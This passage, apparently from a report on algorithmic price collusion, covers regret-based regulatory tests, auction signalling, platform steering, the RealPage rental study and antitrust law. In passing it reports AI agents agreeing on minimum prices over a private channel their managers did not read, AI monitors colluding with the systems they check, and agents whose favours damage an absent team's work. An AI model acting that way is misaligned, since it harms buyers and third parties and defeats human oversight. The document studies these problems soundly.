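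The theorem does not cover how long the programs take, and its result depends on the type of demand. In the whole-number game, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, the same elimination removes only prices of 8 and above. A price of 6 does not dominate 7, because both earn nothing against a rival that charges 1. The stricter condition in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, which compares average profits, does lead to competitive prices in that kind of market.

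Low regret in the ordinary sense is not enough to keep prices competitive. In one of Nisan and Zerah's markets, production is free, every buyer purchases from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in 90% of rounds and both charge 27 in the other 10%. Each earns 2.7 per round on average. The best single price, about 24, would have earned only about 2.3, so neither seller has any regret. But a seller that replaced every 27 with 24 would have earned about 22.9 in those rounds instead of 13.5. Each seller therefore has swap regret, and 24 dominates 27. Nisan and Zerah prove that every program with no swap regret is domination-avoiding.

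### Testing a seller's records

Another advantage of swap regret is that a regulator can estimate it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes allowing any pricing algorithm whose swap regret shrinks towards zero. The regulator would check this from data that the seller records while using the algorithm, without needing the source code or the rivals' data.

The test checks whether a seller behaved competitively, not whether it meant to collude. One reason, given in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), is that a regulator cannot distinguish a seller that charges a high price to lead its rivals from one that doesn't know better. Sellers can pass even if their prices move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because each is responding to higher demand.

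In every round, the seller records its price, its sales, and the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each price. The regulator then takes four steps:

1. It estimates what each price would have sold, by dividing actual sales by the probability of the price. Suppose an algorithm charges 4 in one round out of 20 and sells 6 units when it does. The regulator counts 120 units for that round and none for the other 19, which gives the correct average of 6.
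2. For each price the seller used, it finds the replacement that would have raised profit most. The sum of these gains, per round, is the estimated swap regret.
3. It repeats the calculation for every production cost it considers plausible, and keeps the lowest result.
4. It adds a margin of error, which is larger when the seller has little data or rarely experiments. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target.

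In the original version, the seller has to charge every price on the grid from time to time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If a seller never charges some price, the regulator assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as it did at the nearest lower price it charged. This is the most that demand could allow, so a seller cannot hide regret by avoiding a price.

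The main practical problem is the amount of data the test needs. Suppose there are 15 prices up to a maximum of 1, the seller charges each at least 1% of the time, and the target is 0.01 per round. For 95% confidence, the formula requires about 420 billion rounds. To guarantee 1% for each price by adding random choices, the seller would also have to pick prices at random 15% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, so less data might be enough in practice, but Hartline and his co-authors consider the test better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

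The test can also miss high prices if the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because a high price looks reasonable for a seller with high costs. If the threshold were 0.006, a regulator who thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible would pass the seller.

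That comparison leaves out the margin of error. For a million rounds with this simulation's settings, the formula gives a margin of about 150, while no price was above 0.95, so every seller would have failed the complete test, whether or not it was competing. The simulation is good evidence that costs matter, but it does not show that the test would work with a realistic amount of data.

A seller could also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Innocent sellers can fail, because the test counts only the profit from the current round. A shop that offers a discount to win repeat customers would show regret, and so would a German petrol station that avoided a price cut because it could not raise the price again until noon.

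Binding one seller may not be enough, since a rival that optimises against it can still bring about prices close to the monopoly level. Hartline, Wang and Zhang answer that the rival would fail the test, because two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret and keep prices above the competitive level. This is a good answer if the rule covers every seller. A rule that exempts small firms, or people who set prices by hand, could even help an exempt seller by making its rivals more predictable. A test based on ordinary regret would be weaker still. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller manipulates the other into high prices and both would pass such a test.

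### Hiding rivals' prices

Stopping algorithms from using competitors' prices might be simpler, since a seller that cannot see a rival's price cut should find it hard to punish. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation in *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024). Three or five sellers used PPO or deep Q-networks, two of the neural network methods described earlier. Each program saw every seller's last price in 60 runs, and only its own price and cost in another 30.

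Prices were high whether or not the programs could see their rivals' prices, and profit gains were only slightly lower when they could not. Schlechtinger and colleagues explain that a seller's own profit depends on what its rivals charge, so a program can learn about their prices indirectly even when they are hidden.

The comparison between the two sets of runs is more useful than the price levels. Schlechtinger and colleagues treat 1.01, just above the unit cost of 1, as the competitive price in every run, even though in two thirds of the runs at least some buyers chose a seller partly by chance, so that a lower price made a sale more likely but not certain. The profits they report imply that the lowest price determines how many people buy, even if some of them then buy from a more expensive seller.

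This makes charging more than 1.01 profitable even without collusion. In the version where chance played the largest part, three sellers that all charged 1.01 would earn about 0.33 each. If one alone raised its price to 1.50, it would earn about 10. The runs in which the cheapest seller got every customer are better evidence. In those runs, programs that could not see their rivals' prices still charged more than 1.01, but their profits were lower than in the other runs.

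A ban on using competitors' prices would therefore help most where high prices depend on sellers watching and responding to rivals, as they do in Ivaldi and colleagues' model and seem to in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. It would not address the shared learning errors described by Banchio and Mantegazza and by Wu and Zeevi, which can raise prices even when sellers don't track their rivals.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn's results suggest that a ban on using competitors' prices could backfire, because limiting programs to their own last price helped collusion survive a change of partner. Such a ban would also prevent sellers from matching a competitor's price cuts. These findings have little bearing on bans on pooling confidential data through shared software, the practice at issue in the US government's case against the rent-pricing company RealPage, because the simulated sellers had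 no such data to share.

### Bids that carried messages

Auction rules can limit signals more directly. In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold radio licences for many areas at the same time. Bidders could raise their bids on any licence until nobody wanted to bid more, and could enter any dollar amount above the minimum. The third party here is the public, which receives less money if bidders agree not to compete for the same licences.

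*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2002) describes how some bidders used the last digits of their bids to send messages. In an auction that ended in 1997, US West was competing with McLeod for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market number 378). US West then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was about Rochester, and from the bid itself what it would cost to keep competing there. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

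A small fraction of bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated in this way, but they won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. These bidders may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the signals caused the low prices. Still, a bidder would have little reason to send a message like US West's unless it expected the message to affect a rival.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of preset amounts instead of entering their own, so they could no longer put a market number in the last digits. This coarser price grid reduced competition only slightly in these auctions, because a bidder already had to beat the standing bid by a minimum amount. The rule removed in-between bids that could carry a message but were not needed to outbid anyone.

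Even with the menu, a bidder could retaliate against competition in one area by raising the price in another, and rivals might guess the reason from the timing. Hiding who placed each bid would make this harder, because a bidder would not know whom to punish or whose threat it had received.

### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

An online platform can make undercutting more profitable by deciding which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study two kinds of such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. The simpler kind shows customers only the cheapest sellers. The other also gives a seller that cuts its price an advantage in later periods, as long as it does not raise the price again, which makes it harder for rivals to win the customers back.

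A simplified version of the second rule in the whole-number game shows why the rule can work. Two sellers charge 5, and one cuts its price to 4. If the platform sends every buyer to the price cutter for one extra period, whatever the other seller does, the price cutter earns 24 twice before any punishment starts. By deliberately delaying punishment, the platform raises the critical discount factor exactly as slow detection of a price cut does.

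Johnson and colleagues find that, in theory, steering can greatly benefit buyers even when sellers are extremely patient. The simpler rule looks less promising in their Q-learning simulations. Getting the benefit may require a rule that considers past behaviour and treats sellers unequally, because this stops the programs from taking turns making sales and dividing the profit.

Amazon usually features the cheapest offer, and Musolff still found price increases there, which also suggests that the simpler rule is not enough. Under a stronger rule, buyers see fewer products, which matters if the products differ, and the platform might hide a rival that becomes cheaper during the protected period. A platform that earns a commission on sales also may not choose the rule that is best for its customers.

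### When the lowest bid wins

Public procurement often has the strongest form of steering, because the lowest bidder gets the whole contract. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) simulates this with two or five learning bidders. Each bidder chooses between a fair bid, b, and a higher, collusive bid, αb. If all n bidders are equally strong, each earns αb/n when everyone bids high and b/n when everyone bids fairly. If only one bids fairly, it earns b and the others earn nothing.

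These payoffs give a critical discount factor of

(n − α)/(n − 1).

If the collusive bid is 30% higher than the fair one, this is 0.70 with two bidders and about 0.93 with five. The award rule makes undercutting very tempting, but sufficiently patient bidders could still collude.

In simulations with two equal bidders, both bid high in 58% of rounds when they used upper confidence bound, the only method tested that makes no random choices, and in 3% to 16% of rounds when they used other learning methods. With five equal bidders, the figures were 43% for upper confidence bound and at most 2% for the others.

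Even the 16%, which came from a deep Q-network, probably doesn't reflect coordination. Each of those bidders bid high about 40% of the time, so two bidding independently would both bid high in about 16% of rounds. By contrast, the two upper confidence bound bidders made different choices in only 2% of rounds, which matches the earlier pricing experiments with identical copies of the method. When five bidders differed in strength, they all bid high in only 8% of rounds.

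Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-bid rule generally resists tacit coordination. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because they did not test the same bidders under any other rule, so the learning methods might explain the result. The bidders also had only two bids to choose from. In a real tender, bidders could undercut a high bid slightly, which would make collusion harder, but they could also signal to each other through the exact amount of a bid.

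### Undercutting, signalling and responding

The restrictions differ in which powers they weaken. The table adds large price steps and Germany's noon rule for comparison.

| Restriction | Undercutting | Signalling | Responding to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large price steps | Less profitable | Often easier | Mostly unchanged |
| Price increases only at noon | Harder to reverse | Easier | Cuts still immediate |
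| Preset auction bids | Unchanged | Harder | Unchanged |
| Low swap regret for all sellers | Unchanged | Harder if it costs profit | Only if it pays at once |
| Hidden rival prices | Unchanged | Harder | Less precise |
| Favouring a seller that cut its price | More profitable | Unchanged | Less effective |
| Lowest bid wins | More profitable | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first two restrictions can make undercutting less attractive, and only those two may help sellers collude. The other five leave undercutting at least as profitable as before. A restriction's effect on undercutting is a more reliable guide to whether it helps collusion than the number of moves it removes, but there are exceptions. For example, a price floor still allows undercutting above the floor but can make buyers pay more.

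The effect of limiting sellers' ability to respond can also depend on which sellers are limited. In Brown and MacKay's model, slowing only one seller's responses raises prices, but slowing both sellers' responses equally does not. Johnson and colleagues' steering rule also treats sellers unequally, but it gives the advantage to whichever seller cuts its price, so every seller has a reason to cut first.

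## How a designer can test who gains and who pays

Checking whether a restriction makes undercutting less attractive is a good start, but it does not tell a designer how much anyone gains or loses. A fuller check has four steps:

1. List everyone the restriction affects, including third parties who have no move in the game.
2. Predict what the agents will do with the restriction and without it.
3. Add up the gains and losses, with one account for the agents and another for each group of third parties.
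4. Look for a narrower restriction that would bring the same benefit.

The second step is usually the hardest, because the designer cannot observe a market with and without the restriction at the same time.

### Separate accounts for sellers and buyers

Suppose a restriction raises the price from 1 to 5 in the whole-number game, where buyers purchase 10 − p units at price p and production costs nothing. The sellers' revenue rises from 9 to 25, a gain of 16. Consumer surplus, the usual measure for buyers, is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. If buyers can purchase fractions of a unit, it equals (10 − p)²/2 here, so it falls from 40.5 to 12.5, a loss of 28. The two groups together lose 12.

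Most of the buyers' loss goes to the sellers. Buyers still buy five units and pay 4 more for each, which transfers 20 to the sellers. They also stop buying four units that were worth more to them than the units cost to make. Buyers lose another 8 and sellers lose 4 from those missed sales, and nobody receives that 12.

The table gives the same accounts for a price floor of 3 and for the output cap that Oesterle and Sharon described as a strong case for restrictions.

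| Change | Sellers | Buyers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises from 1 to 5 | +16 | −28 | −12 |
| Floor of 3, if sellers would have charged 1 | +12 | −16 | −4 |
| Floor of 3, if sellers would have charged 5 | −4 | +12 | +8 |
| Oesterle and Sharon's output cap | +324 | −1,134 | −810 |

The output cap costs buyers 3.50 for every 1 that the producers gain. For the floor, suppose again that the sellers' discount factor is 0.7, which is too low to hold the price at 5 once the floor applies. Suppose also that the designer thinks the sellers would have colluded without the floor with probability r. Buyers gain on average if 12r is more than 16(1 − r), that is, if r is above 57%. The total rises on average if r is above 33%. If r is 50%, the floor therefore raises the total on average, but buyers lose.

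In some markets, the total gain to buyers and sellers doesn't show whether sellers are colluding. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) includes a market where the same number of buyers purchase at any price up to a limit. Buyers and sellers together always gain 260 per period, and the price only determines how much each side gets. A designer who maximised the total would have no reason to prefer competition to a cartel.

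Weighing the agents differently does not solve this. Gemp and colleagues also derive a version of the price of anarchy that uses the largest loss of any one agent instead of the sum. This protects the worst-off agent but not the buyers, who are not agents. Carissimo and colleagues come closer by considering a coordination scheme's drawbacks, including its effects on others, but their score is still the agents' average reward.

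### Residents beside the road

Closing the link in Braess's network saves each of the 4,000 drivers 15 minutes, or 1,000 hours in total. If the drivers are the only people affected, the closure easily passes the test. But it also moves half the traffic from the narrow roads to the wide ones, which had been empty.

Suppose 3,000 households live beside the wide roads and none beside the narrow ones. The time drivers save equals 20 minutes per household. If a typical household would give up more than 20 minutes to avoid the noise and fumes, the closure does more harm than good. If just as many households lived beside the narrow roads, and the nuisance rose in proportion to traffic, the relief there would cancel the harm. Travel times are the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from data on the drivers which one applies.

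### What profits and prices leave open

Agents' rewards don't reliably indicate how buyers are doing, even as a warning sign. Lee's GPT sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price, while their buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. A restriction can also raise profits without harming buyers, by lowering the sellers' costs.

High prices are also ambiguous, because they can reflect either collusion or high costs. In the whole-number game, 5 is the monopoly price if production costs nothing. But if each unit costs 4 to make, competing sellers could also charge 5, because a seller who cut its price to 4 would earn nothing. Someone who does not know the costs therefore cannot calculate the competitive price or the collusion index, and the regret test has the same weakness.

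Even when costs are known, the same price can have several causes. Sellers might charge 5 because they belong to a cartel, because the platform allows only 1 and 5, or because one seller's software copies the other's price. Buyers pay the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Stopping the sellers from communicating would end the cartel but would not change which prices the platform allows.

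### Comparisons that narrow it down

A platform can introduce a restriction in some randomly chosen markets and leave the rest until later. If prices rise by 8% where the restriction applies and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The comparison cancels out changes in cost or demand that affect all the markets. Jung and colleagues' study of the German noon rule had no such control group.

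The platform should restrict every seller in some markets and none in others. If it restricted only some sellers in a market, the others might follow their rivals' prices up, which would make the effect look too small. Restricting only some sellers may also have a different effect from restricting them all, as Brown and MacKay's model shows for slow repricing. The test must also run long enough for coordination to develop, which took years in Perth.

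A designer can also check how much of a cost change sellers pass on to buyers, because competing sellers usually pass on more than a monopolist does. If buyers purchase 10 − p units at price p and sellers can charge any price, identical competing sellers pass on all of a cost cut. A monopolist charges (10 + c)/2 when each unit costs c, so it passes on half. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the demand formula implies that two competing sellers would pass on about 91% of a small cost change, and a monopolist about 27%. Passing on half would therefore match monopoly in the first market but fall between monopoly and competition in the second, so the test requires a good estimate of how buyers respond to prices.

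*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) applies a forced cost cut to simulated pricing programs. In one market with two similar sellers, one lowered its price by 56% of the cost cut and the other by 44%. In every condition with learning programs, buyers were worse off on average than at the one-shot equilibrium. The paper does not call this collusion, because programs that had not yet adapted to the new cost would also pass on too little of the cut.

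In a simulation, the researcher knows the costs and can record what buyers gain. *How language model agents reshape price competition* uses Calvano and colleagues' demand model in its second market, with 100 potential buyers per period. Consumer surplus is 71.5 at the competitive price and, by the same formula, about 33 at the monopoly price. With the language model agents in their original setup, it was 33.7. Changing what information the agents received reduced the loss in total welfare to between 2% and 6%. A larger package of changes reduced that loss to 0.8% and raised consumer surplus to 66.1. Buyers were still about 8% worse off than at the competitive price, which the total welfare figure doesn't show.

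Laboratory experiments with people can also catch problems before a product launches. Besides ready-made strategies, Hillenbrand and colleagues tested repricing software with warnings about price wars and with advice from a language model. Most of the variations they tried raised prices. A designer should therefore test features like warnings, which remove no options, as well as formal restrictions.

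### Rental software in 50 American cities

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to distinguish better pricing from coordination in a real market. Many American landlords use software that recommends rents, most of it from RealPage. The dashboard of RealPage's YieldStar program limited property managers to accepting or reviewing the recommended rents, and they reportedly accepted them 80% to 90% of the time.

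The data cover yearly rents and occupancy at 37,216 buildings from 2005 to 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted which program, and when. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings used such a program. YieldStar and its main competitor, LRO, had similar shares until RealPage bought LRO at the end of 2017. The records identify each building's manager only as of 2019, so the study may count some buildings as users too early.

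Better forecasts should lead landlords to cut rents sooner in a recession, but coordination gives them no reason to. In 2009, rents were nearly 4% lower at buildings with the software than at similar buildings in the same area without it. By 2015, they were nearly 3% higher. The 2009 result is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to the market, although the estimated rise in occupancy that year was within the margin of error. Either better forecasts or coordination could explain the higher rents in the recovery.

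Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared users of the same program in different neighbourhoods. Where YieldStar's share of apartments was 10 percentage points higher, its users' rents were about 0.4% higher and their occupancy 0.4 points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. In their model, as more landlords adopt the software, better forecasts alone would make rents and occupancy rise or fall together. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also raise rents and lower occupancy.

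A PYMNTS article describes a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which landlords leave apartments empty without colluding. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 a month now, or $18,000 a year. If waiting a month gives the landlord an even chance of getting $1,900 rather than $1,500, the remaining eleven months bring in $18,700 on average. This could explain why landlords who use the software have both higher rents and more vacancies than other landlords. It doesn't explain as easily why the difference grows when more of their neighbours use it.

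To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim tested two models of landlords' behaviour in ten cities:

1. They estimated how renters respond to rents. An average building that raises its rent by 1% alone loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the apartment buildings in the data did so together, they would lose about 1.3%.
2. They calculated the profit margins that buildings would choose if each owner maximised its own profit, and if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit.
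3. They subtracted each set of margins from the actual rents, which gave the costs that each model implies.
4. They checked the implied costs against factors that should affect competition but not costs, such as how closely rival buildings resemble each other. Under the right model, the unexplained part of the costs should be unrelated to those factors.

Between 2009 and 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program. It could not show whether users of different programs coordinated with each other. The difference between the two sets of margins averaged $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent. Across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software nationwide, that is about $1.26 billion a year, not the $1.5 billion the paper gives. If the merged company coordinated all its users, the difference would be $53.10. Calder-Wang and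 Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference present $53.10 as the average effect, but in the paper it is hypothetical.

All these figures depend heavily on the estimates of demand. The appendix to the White House's analysis, CEA (2024), uses an earlier version of those estimates, in which a building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 4.8% of its tenants if it acted alone and 1.9% if all buildings did the same. In the textbook formula, a seller's most profitable margin is one divided by this sensitivity. The margins in the two cases therefore differ by 31% of the rent under the earlier estimates and 46% under the later ones. Neither figure estimates the effect of actual coordination, which would cover only some of the buildings.

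The test also shows only which of two models fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code and do not claim to have found an agreement. They point out that a program could recommend excessive rents because it underestimates how strongly tenants react to them. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines another possibility, that pooling data changes rents even when landlords compete. Its method finds the range of costs that could explain the rents under any sharing of information. Only rents that cannot be explained this way would require threats of punishment. The work is still preliminary.

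For a designer, the $24.90 covers only some of the gains and losses. It leaves out renters who paid less in 2009 because the software cut rents sooner, and tenants of other buildings, whose rents may have risen in response to the coordinated ones. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates only the effect of coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents. That makes sense for judging coordination, but someone deciding whether to allow the software would need both estimates.

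### Cooperation that harms outsiders

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare, but they acknowledge that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group. Their examples include criminals who use reputation systems to trust each other, students who share answers in an exam, and firms that coordinate prices.

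They nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits those who cooperate by definition, while harm to others is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. They also expect improvements in the ability to coerce others to cancel out when everyone has them. Finally, they note that large cooperative groups seem to have been more successful historically than small parasitic ones.

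The pricing game is a counterexample to the first argument, since buyers lose 28 and sellers gain only 16. But the hypothesis is about widely shared improvements, and the result could change if the buyers could cooperate too. They could offer to pay the sellers 20 to keep the price at 1. Compared with a price of 5, the sellers would then have 29 instead of 25, and the buyers would have 20.5 instead of 12.5. In practice, thousands of buyers would struggle to organise this, and sellers would learn from the payment that threatening to collude is profitable. Dafoe and colleagues do not settle when restricting particular kinds of cooperation does more good than harm.

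*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes more than price-fixing. Some safety methods, for example, use one AI system to check another, which protects people only if the two do not cooperate. Hammond and colleagues also note that there is little research on how to prevent collusion, and that most of it concerns narrow economic settings.

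One of their examples shows why it is important to measure harm as well as collusion. They cite Cartea and colleagues' finding that larger price steps can obstruct collusion. Collusion did happen less often with larger steps, but investors could still pay more.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts agents as colluding only if they communicate, at least implicitly, and their actions harm other agents or third parties. It does not require secrecy or intent. This definition is closer to what a designer needs, although it could miss sellers who charge 5 only because the platform allows no other price above 1. It also leaves the platform's operator, who may not be neutral, to judge what counts as harm.

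### When the agents pay the designer

In the whole-number game, a platform that takes 10% of sales earns 0.9 when the price is 1 and 2.5 when it is 5, so it gains from the price rise, as the sellers do. A platform that charges a fixed fee per unit prefers the lower price, because it collects nine fees instead of five. A platform's fees are therefore a clue to which mistakes it is likely to overlook.

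Companies that sell pricing software face a similar conflict. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Joseph Harrington's argument that these companies should recommend competitive prices because excessive prices would deter customers. They add that coordinated prices become more profitable as more landlords join, which could help a software company keep its customers. Neither incentive depends on what renters want, because renters do not choose the software.

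*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns more generally that people may have no meaningful control over the choices of AI systems that affect them. As a partial safeguard, the designer could announce, before testing a restriction, which accounts it plans to keep, including one for buyers. It could also give the data to someone the agents do not pay. These steps would not remove the conflict of interest, but they would make it harder to leave the buyers out once the results were known.

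### When a restriction also prevents harm

Some restrictions raise prices for a good reason. Suppose each unit sold in the whole-number game causes pollution that costs the neighbours 3. Raising the price from 1 to 5 cuts sales from nine units to five, which saves the neighbours 12 and exactly offsets the combined loss to buyers and sellers. The table compares this with two narrower measures that raise the price only to 3. The tax row assumes that a tax of 2 per unit raises the price by the full 2.

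| Measure | Sellers | Buyers | Neighbours | Public budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 5 | +16 | −28 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Price floor of 3 | +12 | −16 | +6 | 0 | +2 |
| Tax of 2 per unit | −2 | −16 | +6 | +14 | +2 |

A price of 3 does better because it stops only the sales that are worth less to buyers than the harm they cause. The floor and the tax have the same effect on buyers and neighbours, but sellers keep the money under the floor, so they have a reason to support it whether or not they care about pollution. Their support is a reason to check whether another measure would prevent the harm just as well, though it does not show that the harm is invented.

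The same trade-off can arise without prices. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language model agents do each other favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. When the researchers penalised such damage, the share of risky favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that traced errors to the code responsible. Their results suggest that this feedback can help agents choose safer ways to do a favour instead of refusing it.

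A narrower rule than the noon limit might also have worked for German petrol. Requiring each station to honour a displayed price for an hour could protect drivers already on their way without giving all stations the same moment to raise prices. This rule would need its own trial, since stations might respond by displaying higher prices.

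## Where competition law draws the line

A designer can judge a restriction by who gains and who loses, but a court usually has to decide first whether the sellers agreed. If only one of two pairs of sellers had an agreement, it may be the only pair that broke the law, even though both charged the same price and harmed buyers equally.

### Agreements and parallel prices

The main American statute is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains trade to some degree, so the Supreme Court decided early on that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. Under *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling on hotel prices by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, a plaintiff must show that the sellers agreed and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably. Agreement here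 means a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme.

Tacit collusion fails the first part of this test. The Third Circuit cites earlier rulings that a few large sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without acting together, because each can see that the others would match a price cut. Courts do not want to punish a seller for a decision it made alone. They would also struggle to find a suitable order. A judge can tell the members of a cartel to stop meeting, but can hardly tell a seller to set its price as if it had no idea how its rivals would respond, since sellers who compete hard also watch each other's prices.

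When sellers agree on a price, the agreement itself is the offence. The Supreme Court wrote, and the Third Circuit repeats, that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the sellers always stick to them. Suppose two sellers in the whole-number game agree to charge 5, then undercut each other until the price is back at 1. They may have broken the law even though buyers paid the competitive price. If the sellers had instead reached 5 just by watching each other, they would not have broken the law, although their buyers would be worse off by 28.

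Sellers rarely leave written proof of an agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", which make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit names three kinds:

- The sellers had a motive to fix prices.
- They acted against their own interests, in ways that would make no sense in a competitive market.
- Other evidence points to a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances or a sudden change in how they do business.

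The first two often prove little when a market has only a few sellers. All of them would like higher prices, and each may avoid undercutting simply because it expects the others to match its price cut.

### Why learning programs are a poor fit

Suppose two firms each buy a Q-learning program, set it to maximise profit, and end up with prices well above the competitive level. The firms have made no agreement, and the programs have exchanged only prices. Researchers disagree about whether such prices result from the programs punishing price cuts or from poor learning, but neither looks much like an agreement.

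The plus factors can even mislead a judge. The programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations missed chances to earn much more. A seller that does this seems to be acting against its own interests, so a judge might infer an agreement when the program had only stopped exploring. A program that had actually learned to collude would look less suspicious, because keeping its price high is in its own interest if its rival would punish any price cut.

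A seller's commitment to a pricing rule can also raise prices without an agreement. When one seller's software copies its rival's price, the rival may charge the monopoly price. Both sellers have acted alone, though the first may have chosen the software to produce this effect.

Language models leave more evidence because they write down their plans. But one agent's plan to avoid a price war does not by itself show an agreement with the others. Anthropic's experiment with a private channel is a harder case, because the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If people had sent those messages, they would have formed an ordinary cartel. But if the sellers' managers neither requested nor read the messages, a court would have to decide whether an agreement between programs counts as an agreement between the firms that use them.

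### Judging a rule that may do some good

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement harmed competition. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up a market. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, which means they examine the market and weigh the harm to competition against the competitive benefits that the defendants claim.

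Suppose shoppers on a marketplace complain that prices change before they can check out. The two sellers from the whole-number game meet and agree that their selling agents must hold each displayed price for an hour and may charge only 1, 3 or 5.

This rule clearly involves an agreement. If the marketplace had imposed it without consulting the sellers, a plaintiff would need evidence of an understanding among the sellers. If each seller had independently programmed its agent this way, there would be only parallel conduct. The agents' action space and the likely effect on prices are the same in all three cases.

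The sellers could argue that the rule is not price-fixing because each agent may still charge 1. A plaintiff could answer that the sellers jointly ruled out 2 and 4, the most profitable prices for undercutting 3 and 5. The sellers would have a stronger case for applying the rule of reason to the hour-long hold, because it does not limit which price a seller may choose.

A court weighing harm against benefit would also treat the two parts differently. The hold gives shoppers the reliable prices they asked for. It also keeps a rival from responding to a price cut for up to an hour, so it probably makes collusion harder. The sellers would struggle to justify the price list, because the hold alone keeps prices from changing before checkout. The list also creates a second one-shot equilibrium at 3, which costs buyers more than sellers gain.

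A designer should count the neighbours' gain in the earlier pollution example, but an American court might not count it in the sellers' favour. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that agencies should not offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. The expert thinks the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such offsetting, and that accepting one such benefit would invite many others. On this view, the sellers should ask lawmakers for a pollution rule instead of agreeing on one themselves.

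### Two hotel cases about the same software

Competitors who use the same pricing software can share information through it without talking to each other. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and each seller's contract with it as a spoke. To prove price-fixing, a plaintiff must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the sellers themselves.

Hotel guests have brought two such cases over Rainmaker, Cendyn's software for recommending room prices. The first, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, concerned casino hotels in Las Vegas. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the complaint, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on appeal in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

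The second case concerns casino hotels in Atlantic City, which also won at first. The trial court dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the hotels had adopted Rainmaker at different times over 14 years and could still set their own prices. It also found that the guests had not clearly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let an algorithmic price-fixing claim go forward.

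The main difference between the Las Vegas and Atlantic City cases seems to be the private data. *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), from the free-market Cato Institute, describes the Las Vegas software as relying on public market data, which would make it more like a hired analyst than a go-between. The Atlantic City guests allege that every hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its current prices and occupancy, and knew that its competitors were doing the same. Each hotel could then follow the software's recommendations without worrying that the others would undercut it.

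The guests' other allegations make it harder to see the software as mere advice:

- The hotels accepted the recommended price 90% of the time.
- Cendyn told them to override it only in extreme circumstances, and scored them on how often they did.
- A former Cendyn executive encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.
- Hotels kept room prices up while more rooms stood empty, although empty rooms also meant fewer gamblers.

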